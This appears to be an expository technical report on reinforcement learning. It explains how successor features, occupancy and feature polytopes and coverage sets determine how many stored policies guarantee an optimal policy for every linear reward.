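# Policy sets that contain an optimal policy for every linear reward

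## What does it mean to prepare policies for every linear reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error to collect a high total of some numerical reward. Normally a designer fixes the reward first, and the agent then looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns as much of that reward as possible. This search can take millions of interactions with the environment, and the agent has to repeat it when the designer changes the reward.

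Often the change is mild. The environment works as before and the same few quantities matter, but their relative weights have shifted. An agent that expects such shifts can learn a set of policies beforehand and, once it has the new weights, run the stored policy that performs best under them. The problem is to choose the set so that it contains an optimal or near-optimal policy for any weights.

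*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a public transport system that trades commuters' travel time against pollution. Economists can put a price on the lost time, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly, and a complex network may take too long to replan every day. So the operator plans once, in advance, for all prices, and each day uses the plan that suits the current price. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives the similar examples of a factory with a stable production line and volatile prices, and an animal for which the values of water and food change with thirst and hunger. In all these cases, preparing policies in advance helps only if replanning is too slow to finish between when the agent learns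 the weights and when it has to act.

An agent can also prepare only part of a policy in advance. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, considers a dispatch hub that must reserve some transport corridors before it knows how much weight its customers place on time, fuel and careful handling. The hub commits only to a menu of first moves and plans the rest of each route once it knows the weights. Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning instead aims to leave no planning for later. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes the goal as an agent that trains without any reward and then performs well at once on whatever reward it receives, with no further training or planning. How much computation "at once" allows is unsettled. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, reserve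 the strictest sense of the term for methods whose lookup time does not grow with the number of stored behaviors. Searching through a list of policies does not meet this condition, but they leave open whether it should still count as zero-shot.

### Features, weights and successor features

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

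Here everything in that list stays fixed except the reward. At each step the agent observes d numbers, the features φ(s,a,s'), and its reward is the dot product w·φ, where w is a weight vector. For example, features (2, 1) with weights (0.5, 0.5) give a reward of 0.5×2 + 0.5×1 = 1.5. The agent has the features from the start and receives w later.

How much linearity restricts the reward depends on the choice of features. Barreto and colleagues point out that any given reward can itself be made a feature. More generally, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) note in *It's a matter of timescale* that every reward that depends on the state is linear if there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weight vector is then the list of rewards, and d equals the number of states. The linearity assumption is therefore restrictive only when d is small.

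The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the expected discounted sum of the features under that policy:

ψ = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the expectation. The policy's value is

E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …] = w·ψ.

Because ψ contains all the dynamics and w contains all the preferences, an agent that has ψ for a stored policy can evaluate that policy under a new reward with d multiplications and no new experience. Two policies with the same ψ also have the same value under every w, however differently they behave. For example, with γ = 0.9, a policy that produces features (1, 0) at every step forever has ψ = (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, 0) = (10, 0). A policy that produces (10, 0) at the first step and zero features afterwards has the same ψ, so no linear reward can distinguish the two.

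Barreto and colleagues define ψ separately for each state and action. In this report, unless a state is given, ψ means the average of those vectors over the starting states and the policy's first action, so each policy has one vector. Because of this averaging, whether a policy belongs in the set can depend on where the agent starts, as Roijers and colleagues stress.

Papers also scale ψ differently. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) multiplies it by 1 − γ, which turns the (10, 0) above into (1, 0). This rescales every value and regret but never changes the ranking of policies.

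The set W of possible weights makes a much bigger difference. Roijers and colleagues require weights that are positive and sum to one, which is natural when every feature is something the user wants more of. Zahavy and colleagues allow all vectors of length at most one, so w can point in any direction. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, restrict themselves to non-negative weights "without loss of generality", arguing that rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. That argument covers scale but not sign. Dividing (3, 1) by 4 gives (0.75, 0.25), which is in their set, but no positive factor will bring (−1, −1) into it. The restriction therefore excludes real tasks unless one adds the negative of each feature as an extra feature, which doubles d.

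### An example with five actions

Suppose there is one starting state with five actions, each of which ends the episode immediately. There are five deterministic policies, one per action, and the discount has no effect. The second column below lists each policy's feature totals, which are also its successor features ψ. The other columns give w·ψ for four choices of the weights w.

| Action | ψ | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.9, 0.1) | w = (0.2, 0.8) | w = (−1, −1) |
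|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 5 | 9 | 2 | −10 |
| B | (8, 6) | 7 | 7.8 | 6.4 | −14 |
| C | (0, 10) | 5 | 1 | 8 | −10 |
| D | (4, 7) | 5.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 | −11 |
| E | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | −6 |

B is best under equal weights, A when the first feature dominates, and C when the second does. E is the best of the five only when both features are costs. D is not the best in any column.

Regret is the optimal value under w minus the value the agent obtains under w. Under equal weights the optimum is 7, so an agent that runs D has a regret of 7 − 5.5 = 1.5 and one that runs A has a regret of 2. Under (0.2, 0.8) the optimum is 8, and an agent that runs B has a regret of 1.6. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the term for a different setting, in which the agent must work out the weights from the rewards it meets while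 acting, and regret accumulates over the steps it spends running policies for the wrong weights. In this section, the agent receives w exactly before it acts, so any regret comes from policies missing from its stored set.

The simplest way for an agent to use stored policies is the set-max policy. Once w is known, the agent computes w·ψ for each stored policy and runs the best one from start to finish. If it stores only A and C, it obtains max(9, 1) = 9 under (0.9, 0.1), which is optimal. Under equal weights it obtains max(5, 5) = 5, a regret of 2, because B is missing.

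A mixed policy also uses several members, but it draws one at random at the start and follows it to the end (Abbeel and Ng, 2004, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Its successor features are the weighted average of its members'. Choosing A or C with equal probability gives ½(10, 0) + ½(0, 10) = (5, 5), a vector that none of the five actions produces. This mixture is worth exactly 5 for any w whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

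The mixture's steady return is useful to an agent that must commit before it sees w, but a handicap for one that can wait. Under w = (0.9, 0.1), the mixture still earns 5, while the set-max policy over the same two members earns 9. Zahavy and colleagues point out that, in general, mixing the best member of a set with a weaker one does worse than using the best member alone. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) cites a theorem that every mixed policy has a stochastic policy of equal value, so the coin flip achieves no value that ordinary randomized behavior can't.

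### One problem under two names

Two research communities arrived at this problem separately. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment returns a vector of rewards, one for each objective, such as speed, energy use and safety. A user's preferences combine these rewards into a single number, and if the combination is a weighted sum, the preferences can be written as a vector of weights w. In successor-feature transfer, which Barreto and colleagues began, one environment has many tasks, each with its own w, and the goal is for the agent to reuse on a new task what it learned on old ones.

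Alegre and colleagues showed in 2022 that transfer with successor features and multi-objective reinforcement learning are the same problem when preferences are linear. They knew of only one earlier work that had discussed the resemblance, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), which did so briefly. A transfer problem with d features becomes a multi-objective problem with d objectives if the i-th reward at every step is defined as the i-th feature. The multi-objective value of a policy, which is the expected discounted sum of the reward vector, is then the expected discounted sum of the features, ψ. Tasks correspond to preferences, so a policy that is optimal for the task w is also optimal for the preference w. Any algorithm that learns successor features therefore also learns multi-objective values, and vice versa.

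In the example, (8, 6) could equally be eight units of throughput and six of safety instead of two features of a task. This equivalence lets each field use the other's methods. Multi-objective research already had algorithms for building complete sets of policies, and transfer research had generalized policy improvement, which combines stored policies state by state and does at least as well as the set-max policy.

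Mertens and colleagues observe that multi-objective work usually starts from a few objectives chosen by experts, while transfer work tends to learn its features and use many of them. They also note that the equivalence between the two fields stops when preferences are not a weighted sum. A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to each step, to each whole episode, or to the average over many episodes, but with other preferences the result depends on this choice. For example, suppose a user cares only about the smaller of the two totals. The coin flip between A and C has average totals of (5, 5), which this user rates at 5, but every episode ends in (10, 0) or (0, 10), which the user rates at 0.

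### What a prepared set might promise

The strongest guarantee is that the set contains an optimal policy for every w in W. A set with this property is called a coverage set, or a convex coverage set in the multi-objective literature. When several policies are optimal for some w, the set needs only one of them, so a problem can have more than one coverage set. The set-max policy over a coverage set has zero regret for every w in W because it can always pick an optimal policy from the set.

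A finite environment always has a finite coverage set. Fixing w gives an ordinary Markov decision process, and Roijers and colleagues recall the classical theorem that such a process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. There are finitely many policies of that kind, so storing all of them would give a coverage set, but the list would be impractically long for anything but a toy problem. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, write that even trimmed-down coverage sets take too much computation to construct for complex tasks.

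A weaker requirement is regret of at most ε for every w, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. A set that meets it is called an ε-coverage set. Take the set {A, B} in the example, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Its regret is greatest at w = (0, 1), where B earns 6 and C, which is not in the set, would earn 10, so the smallest ε it achieves is 4. Bounding regret at every w is stricter than the aim stated at the start of Alegre and colleagues' 2022 paper, which is a small average regret over weights drawn uniformly from W, because a set can have low average regret and still have high regret at a few weightings.

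The remaining guarantee sets a minimum on the value the agent earns, rather than a maximum on how far that value falls below the optimum. The worst-case value of a set is the lowest value that its set-max policy obtains over all w in W. For {A, B} it is 6, again at (0, 1). Zahavy and colleagues look for the set of n policies with the highest worst-case value. The agent first chooses its set, then an adversary who can see the set chooses w, and finally the agent runs the best policy in the set for that w.

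## Which policies can be optimal for some linear reward?

In the five-action example, D was not the best action under any of the four weightings in the table, but it might be the best under another. We can't rule this out by testing more weightings, because there are infinitely many, but we can do so using geometry. If each policy is a point in space, the achievable points fill a convex shape with flat sides, and an agent only needs the policies at the corners of that shape.

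### The occupancy polytope

The occupancy measure ρ of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γP(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + …]

Not every list of shares is achievable, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, write this requirement as one equation for each state s, where μ(s) is the probability of starting there:

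Σₐ ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ p(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')

The second sum runs over all state-action pairs (s',a'). The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side adds the starts in s and the transitions into s. Adding the equations for all states gives total = (1 − γ) + γ × total, so the shares sum to one.

Every policy satisfies these flow equations, and every non-negative solution comes from some policy. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total time spent in s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s. If the agent never visits s, this ratio is 0/0, and the policy can take any action there, as Luo and Pappas (2026) point out in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.

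The achievable occupancy measures are therefore the solutions of finitely many linear equations and inequalities. The set of these solutions is bounded because no share can exceed one, so it is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its vertices are the points that are not mixtures of other points in the set.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that the vertices are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure were a mixture of two others. The policy spends no time on actions it never takes, and shares of time cannot be negative, so the other two spend no time on those actions either. They must then act as the deterministic policy does in every state it visits, so all three have the same occupancy measure, which is a contradiction. Conversely, every vertex is the only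 optimum for some reward. Since every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, the vertex must be that policy's occupancy measure.

Agarwal and colleagues work through a case with two states, 0 and 1, in which one action stays put and the other switches state. Let x be the share of time the agent spends staying in state 0, and y the share it spends staying in state 1. The flow equations then fix the two remaining shares. If the agent starts in state 0 and γ = 0.9, the constraints reduce to x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 0.9x + y ≤ 0.9. This is a triangle with three vertices:

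- (1, 0): stay in state 0 forever.
- (0, 0.9): switch once, then stay in state 1.
- (0, 0): switch at every step.

The four deterministic policies correspond to only three vertices. Two of the policies never leave state 0, so they behave identically and share a vertex, even though they choose different actions in state 1.

### The feature polytope

Successor features are a weighted sum of these shares. Up to the factor 1 − γ, which changes no ranking,

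ψ = Σ ρ(s,a) φ̄(s,a),

where φ̄(s,a) is the average of φ(s,a,s') over the possible next states. This map from ρ to ψ is linear, so it turns mixtures into mixtures in the same proportions and the occupancy polytope into another polytope, the feature polytope. The occupancy polytope can have thousands of dimensions, while the feature polytope has at most d, one for each feature.

Every vertex v of the feature polytope is attained by some deterministic policy. Take any occupancy measure that maps to v and write it as a mixture of vertices of the occupancy polytope, each of which is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. The map is linear, so v is the same mixture of their images. Since a vertex is not a mixture of other points, each of those images must equal v.

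The converse can fail because a vertex of the occupancy polytope can project to a point inside the feature polytope, much as a corner of a cube can fall inside the cube's shadow. Luo and Pappas note this for long-run average costs. In the five-action example, the occupancy measures are the probability distributions over the five actions, and each action is a vertex. After the projection to two features, only A, B, C and E are still vertices. D = (4, 7) falls inside because choosing B, C and E with probabilities 19/44, 17/44 and 8/44 also gives (4, 7).

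The same thing happens when rewards depend only on the state. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study this case in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, where a policy's point records only how long it spends in each state. They note that some deterministic policies are then not vertices. For example, the policy that switches at every step spends 10/19 of its discounted time in state 0, while the policy that stays there spends all of it and the policy that switches once spends a tenth. Since 10/19 lies between 0.1 and 1, the alternating policy's point is a mixture of the other two. This policy can be the only optimum if the reward depends on the action, for example by penalizing staying put, but not if the reward depends on the state alone.

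### Why the vertices are enough, and why all of them matter

Eysenbach and colleagues state that, in their polytope, every reward has an optimal policy at a vertex, and every vertex is optimal for some reward. Both facts also hold for the feature polytope.

The first follows from averaging. Any achievable ψ is a mixture of vertices λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, so its value under w is the weighted average λ₁(w·v₁) + … + λₙ(w·vₙ). This average cannot exceed the largest w·vᵢ, so at least one vertex does at least as well as ψ.

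The second fact is trivial as stated, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal. A stronger and more useful version is that for every vertex v there is a w under which v is strictly better than every other achievable point. To construct w, let Q be the set of all mixtures of the other vertices, which does not contain v. Let q be the point of Q nearest to v, and take w = v − q. If some point of Q scored higher than q under w, moving from q towards it would bring us closer to v, which contradicts the choice of q. So every point of Q scores at most w·q, while v scores w·q plus the squared distance between v and q.

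For B = (8, 6), the nearest mixture of A, C and E is (6, 4), so w = (2, 2). B is worth 28 under these weights, A and C are worth 20, and E is worth 12.

So a set of policies contains an optimal policy for every linear reward exactly when it has a policy at every vertex of the feature polytope. If it misses a vertex, it has regret under the weights just constructed, because no policy elsewhere in the polytope, randomized or not, is optimal for those weights. Yang proves that a menu of first moves likewise loses nothing under any linear reward if and only if the routes it leaves open reach every vertex. Eysenbach and colleagues use the term "vertex discovery problem" for finding the smallest set of policies that reaches every vertex of their polytope.

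D is not a vertex, so the set need not contain it. Its value is always a weighted average of the values of B, C and E, so it matches the best of them only when all three are equal, which happens only when w = 0.

### The weights under which each vertex wins

A vertex v is optimal under w when w·v ≥ w·u for every other vertex u. Each of these conditions is linear in w, and multiplying w by a positive number doesn't affect it. So the set of weights for which v is optimal is a cone, a wedge spreading out from the origin. Together, the vertices' cones fill the space of weights and overlap only at their borders. Geometers call this arrangement the normal fan.

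For B, the comparison with A gives 8w₁ + 6w₂ ≥ 10w₁, or w₂ ≥ w₁/3. The comparison with C gives w₂ ≤ 2w₁. B therefore wins for all directions between (3, 1) and (1, 2). The other cones follow in the same way:

| Vertex | Wins between these directions | Angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| B | (3, 1) and (1, 2) | 45.0° |
| C | (1, 2) and (−7, −3) | 139.8° |
| E | (−7, −3) and (−3, −7) | 43.6° |
| A | (−3, −7) and (3, 1) | 131.6° |

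When w lies on a border, the policies optimal on either side are both optimal, and so is every mixture of them. In general, the optimal points for a given w form a face of the polytope, which may be a vertex, an edge or a higher-dimensional face. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this description for environments whose losses change between episodes.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that two deterministic policies joined by an edge differ in just one state, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, provided that the agent can start in any state. So when the weights move from one cone into the next, the optimal policy typically changes its action in a single state.

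A set of policies covers W if every w in W lies in the cone of some policy in the set. When W is all directions, this requires A, B, C and E. When W contains only non-negative weights that sum to one, A, B and C are enough, because E's cone lies entirely outside W. For w = (w₁, 1 − w₁), the values are 10w₁ for A, 6 + 2w₁ for B and 10 − 10w₁ for C. C is optimal up to w₁ = 1/3, B between 1/3 and 3/4, and A above 3/4. If the designer also knows that w₁ will stay between 0.4 and 0.7, B alone is a coverage set.

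The cones also explain why testing only a few weights can mislead. Yang gives an example with three outcomes, (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), where each weight lies between −1 and 1. If the agent keeps only the first two outcomes, one of them is still optimal at all four corners of the square of weights, (±1, ±1), so testing the corners doesn't reveal that an outcome is missing. But the cone of (1, 2) is a wedge around the direction (1, 0), which passes between the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Under w = (1, 0), the missing outcome is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

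### Pareto-optimal and linearly optimal policies

Researchers working on multi-objective problems often look for Pareto-optimal policies instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, meaning that no other policy is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Among the five actions, A, B, C and D are Pareto-optimal. B beats D on the first feature but gives only 6 of the second, and C does the reverse.

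A policy can be Pareto-optimal among the deterministic policies but never optimal for a linear reward, as D is. It could still be the right choice for a user with other preferences. For example, someone who needs at least 4 units of the first feature and otherwise wants as much of the second as possible would pick D from the five.

Allowing randomized policies removes this gap. A coin flip between B and C has ψ = (4, 8), which dominates D. The Pareto-optimal points are then those on the edges from A to B and from B to C. Li and colleagues state a lemma that, in any set of points, a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is optimal for some strictly positive weights. This is false in general, since D is a counterexample in the set of five, but it holds for polytopes, which is where they use it. So for non-negative weights, the linearly optimal vertices lie on the Pareto front, apart from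 possible ties when some weight is zero, and the agent never has to store the infinitely many points along the edges.

Pareto optimality is the wrong test when weights can be negative. B dominates E on both features, so an algorithm that removes dominated policies would remove E, even though E is the only optimal action under w = (−1, −1).

### When restricting the weights loses nothing

Alegre and colleagues restrict the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Rescaling alone does not justify this restriction, because it cannot change a weight's sign. The restriction still loses nothing in one important case, but for a different reason.

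Suppose each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Exactly one feature is active at each step, so adding a constant c to every weight adds c to the reward at every step. This changes every policy's value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, with three states and w = (−3, 1, 0), adding 3 to each weight gives (0, 4, 3), and dividing by 7 gives (0, 4/7, 3/7), which has the same optimal policies as w. If episodes can end, the end has to count as a state with its own feature, because otherwise adding a positive constant would favor policies that keep the episode going.

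With general features, this shift changes the task. One of Alegre and colleagues' test environments has three features, one for each class of object. With w = (−1, −1, −1), an agent should avoid all objects. Adding 1 to each weight makes the objects irrelevant to its reward, and adding 2 means it should collect them. In the five-action example, adding 2 to each component of (−1, −1) gives (1, 1) and changes the optimal action from E to B.

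The restriction does no harm if the designer knows in advance which features are costs and records them as negative numbers. In the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark, where a submarine searches for treasure under time pressure, the second feature is −1 at every step, so a positive weight on it penalizes delay. The restriction causes problems only when the sign of a weight can change from one task to the next.

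The repair is to add the negative of every feature. Positive weights stay on the original features, and the absolute values of negative weights go on the negated copies. Dividing every weight by the total then makes them sum to one. With the extended features (φ₁, φ₂, −φ₁, −φ₂), the weights (−1, −1) become (0, 0, ½, ½). E is then worth −3, A and C −5, and B −7, so E is optimal, as it should be. For features that are always 0 or 1, Yang adds 1 − φᵢ instead of −φᵢ. This works because all of Yang's routes have the same length, so the extra 1s add the same total to each route.

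Adding the single feature −(φ₁ + … + φ_d) is enough, so the number of features need not double. We can represent a signed w by adding to every weight a constant c large enough to make them all non-negative, then giving the new feature the weight c to cancel the change. Either fix restores all weight directions, so the agent again needs a policy at every vertex of the original feature polytope, including E.

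### Coverage depends on where the agent starts

The start distribution μ appears in the flow equations, so both polytopes depend on it. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) draws a separate feature polytope for each starting state of a small grid world. The polytope for the top-left square has five corners, each belonging to a policy that is optimal from that square under a different reward. One of these policies is "always go down", which is optimal when both features have a weight of −1.

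A set that covers one start can fail badly from another. Return to the two states, with one feature for staying in state 0 and one for staying in state 1. For an agent that starts in state 0, these three policies cover all directions:

- stay in both states;
- switch in state 0 and stay in state 1;
- switch in both states.

Now let the agent start in state 1 and receive a reward of 1 each time it stays in state 0. The best plan is to switch once and then stay, which earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The first two stored policies never leave state 1, and the third never stays, so all three earn 0.

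Replacing the first policy with "stay in state 0, switch in state 1" fixes this. The two policies behave identically from state 0, so the new set still covers that start, and it also covers a start in state 1. But it doesn't cover an agent that starts in either state with equal probability and must choose its policy before seeing which. If staying in either state gives a reward of 1, the best policy always stays and earns 10, while the best stored policy earns 9.5. Covering this random start requires all four deterministic policies.

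Li and colleagues show that if a start distribution gives every state a positive probability, a deterministic policy that is optimal on average over that distribution is optimal from every state. If it were suboptimal from some state, replacing it with a policy that is optimal from every state would raise the average. A deterministic coverage set for such a distribution is therefore a coverage set for every start.

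Approximate coverage gives a weaker guarantee for individual states. If the average regret is at most ε, the regret from a state s is only guaranteed to be at most ε/μ(s). If one episode in a hundred starts in s, this bound is 100ε.

The starting state doesn't matter if the objective is average reward per step over unlimited time and every policy has a single group of states that it keeps returning to. Luo and Pappas make these assumptions, so their polytope is the same for every starting state.

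## How many policies are needed?

The Deep Sea Treasure grid has 110 cells and four actions, so it has up to 4^110 (about 10^66) deterministic policies. Alegre and colleagues count only ten in its coverage set for non-negative weights, one for each treasure. But in some environments with only two features, the smallest coverage set grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Accepting a little regret can greatly reduce the number of policies needed, but mainly when there are few features.

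### The exact minimum

A weight vector strictly exposes a vertex of the feature polytope if that vertex is the only optimal point under it. A coverage set needs a separate policy for every vertex that some w in W strictly exposes. Yang proves this as follows. Every policy, including a randomized one, has a single vector ψ. Under a w that strictly exposes the vertex v, a policy is optimal only if its ψ equals v. The same policy therefore can't be optimal under two weight vectors that strictly expose different vertices.

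When W includes every direction, it strictly exposes every vertex, so the minimum is the number of vertices.

For a smaller W, one policy per strictly exposed vertex is enough if every w in W has weights in W arbitrarily close to it with a single optimal vertex. There are finitely many vertices, so as these weights approach w, some vertex is optimal for infinitely many of them and, by continuity, for w too. The set of non-negative weights that sum to one meets this condition, which is why the five-action example needs three policies for those weights and four for all directions. The condition fails if W contains only (0.75, 0.25), where A and B are both worth 7.5. Neither is strictly exposed, but the agent still needs one policy.

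When the condition holds, every coverage set of the minimum size contains the same vectors, as Alegre and colleagues noted in 2025. The policies can still differ, because several policies may share a vector.

### Chains of two-way choices

Yang also describes an environment in which the minimum number of policies grows exponentially with the number of stages. The agent passes through d stages, and at stage i it collects either one unit of feature i or nothing. The possible totals are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each corner is the only optimal total when the features it includes have weight 1 and the others have weight −1. So if weights can be negative, the set needs 2^d policies, or 1,048,576 for 20 stages. Discounting shrinks the later features, which turns the cube into a box with the same number of corners.

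With non-negative weights, one policy is enough for this chain, because collecting everything is always optimal. But the number of policies needed is exponential again if each stage instead offers a choice between one unit of one feature and one unit of another, so that d features make d/2 stages. The agent should always take the feature with the larger weight, and each of the 2^(d/2) patterns of choices is the only optimum for some non-negative weights. With 20 features, that is 1,024 policies. Yang's conversion from signed to non-negative weights, which adds a feature 1 − φᵢ for each φᵢ, turns the first chain into one of this kind.

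In both chains, every stage has its own features. Far fewer policies are needed when many stages share a few features. Suppose there are k stages with two actions each, and let gᵢ be the difference between the discounted feature vectors of the two actions at stage i. The agent should take the first action if w·gᵢ is positive and the second if it is negative, so the optimal policy depends only on the signs of these k numbers. Each equation w·gᵢ = 0 describes a plane through the origin of weight space (a line if d = 2, a hyperplane if d > 3). The number of policies needed is therefore R(k,d), the number of regions into which k such planes divide d-dimensional space.

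Adding the last plane splits every region that it crosses. The number of these regions equals the number of pieces into which the other k − 1 planes cut the new plane, which has dimension d − 1. Therefore

R(k,d) = R(k−1,d) + R(k−1,d−1).

One plane makes two regions, and in one dimension there are always two. Starting from these values, the recursion gives

R(k,d) = 2 × [C(k−1,0) + C(k−1,1) + … + C(k−1,d−1)],

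where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The formula assumes generic features, meaning that no group of d or fewer differences is linearly dependent. Special alignments can only reduce the count.

Suppose an agent goes through three stages, at which it can collect (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively or decline. By the formula, 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the eight policies are needed. Under the other two, the agent accepts only the third offer or only the first two. Both give a total of (1, 1), which lies in the middle of the hexagon formed by the other six totals.

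The table gives the minimum for 20 stages, which have 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

| Features d | Policies needed for all weight directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 382 |
| 4 | 2,320 |
| 5 | 10,072 |
| 10 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

For a fixed number of features d, the number of policies needed grows roughly as k^(d−1), which is polynomial in the number of stages k. It grows much faster as features are added. Alegre and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that coverage sets often grow exponentially with the number of features.

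### Two features can already require a very large set

In these chains, the agent's choices never affect where it goes next. When choices do affect this, the number of policies needed can be superpolynomial in the number of states, even with only two features. The evidence comes from research on shortest paths.

Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, study directed graphs without cycles in which each edge has length aλ + b, where a and b depend on the edge and λ is the same for every edge. The shortest path from a start node to a target node changes as λ varies, and they ask how many different paths are shortest in turn. This is a coverage problem with two features, in which nodes are states, each edge has the features (−a, −b), and the weights are (λ, 1).

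Carstensen is credited with proving in 1983 that a graph with n nodes can need n^Ω(log n) routes, which means at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0. Mulmuley and Shah showed in 2001 that this remains true when the numbers on the edges have only about (log n)³ bits. Gusfield's upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)) shows that the count can't grow much faster. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) attributes the results to the same people. The quantity n^(log n) grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. For n = 1,024 and base-2 logarithms, it is 2^100, compared with 2^1024.

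The upper bound comes from repeatedly cutting the graph in half. Suppose the graph has m layers of n nodes each. Every path passes through some node v in the middle layer, and the shortest path through v joins the shortest path to v with the shortest path onward. Each of these two paths crosses half as many layers. If each takes at most f different forms as λ rises, the combined path takes at most 2f. There are n choices of v, so the whole graph has at most 2nf shortest paths as λ rises. After about log m halvings only one layer is left, and the bound is roughly (2n)^(log m).

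The lower bound uses a graph built recursively. Each step joins copies of the previous graph, which multiplies the number of nodes by a constant and the number of shortest routes by n. After log n steps, the graph has polynomially many nodes but about n^(log n) shortest routes.

Gajjar and Radhakrishnan extended the lower bound to planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing. This refuted a 2009 conjecture by Nikolova that such graphs need only polynomially many routes. Since planar graphs fit into grids with a modest increase in size, the bound also holds for n × n grids. So even a grid world with two features per move can have a superpolynomial coverage set.

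The shortest-path problem has no discount and allows negative λ, but neither difference affects the conclusion. Yang pads routes with zero-feature steps so that every route reaches a given node at the same time. Dividing the features at step t by γ^t then cancels the discount. To avoid negative weights, we can replace λ by λ − c for a large constant c. An edge's cost becomes aλ + (b − ac), which is still linear in λ, and the shortest route now changes only at positive λ.

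These large counts depend on finely tuned numbers. If transitions are deterministic and each step adds 0 or 1 to each feature, the totals after H steps are whole numbers between 0 and H, so there are at most (H + 1)^d possible vectors, as Yang notes. For 100 steps and two features, that is at most 10,201 vectors, of which only the vertices matter. The graph's layout can also limit the count. The survey cites a result by Correa and colleagues that the optimal route changes at most m − 1 times in a series-parallel graph with m edges. Such a graph consists of smaller ones joined end to end or side by side.

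Less is known beyond this case. For three features, Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove an upper bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)), but their method fails for more than three. When transitions are random, the agent chooses among occupancy measures instead of routes. Finding the best one is a linear program, and according to the survey, Murty constructed linear programs with n variables and one parameter that have 2^(n/2) different optimal solutions. These examples rule out a small bound for linear programs in general, but they don't show that two features can require exponentially many policies, because they aren't Markov decision processes.

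### When every state is a feature

The largest sets arise when the reward can be any function of the state, so that d equals the number of states |S|. For this setting, Eysenbach and colleagues pose the vertex discovery problem of finding the smallest set of policies that reaches every vertex. The number of vertices is at most the number of deterministic policies, |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions. For ten states and four actions, this limit is 1,048,576. The actual number can be much smaller. With two states, the polytope is a line segment, so it has two vertices however many actions there are. But Eysenbach and colleagues present an example in which every deterministic policy has its own vertex.

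They use these counts to test skill discovery, a popular way of preparing for unknown rewards. Skill-discovery algorithms train a policy without any reward and give it an extra input z, so that each value of z produces a different behavior, or skill. Many of them maximize the mutual information between z and the states the agent visits, which measures how well an observer could guess z from those states. The question is whether, with enough values of z, the skills would include an optimal policy for every reward.

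Eysenbach and colleagues prove that skills learned by maximizing mutual information generally don't include an optimal policy for every reward. The mutual information between skills and states equals the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between each skill's state distribution and the average over all skills. To maximize it, an algorithm puts probability only on the policies whose state distributions are farthest from that average. These distributions lie at vertices of the set of achievable state distributions, so every skill is optimal for some reward. But they are all equally far from the average, and any vertex closer to it is left out.

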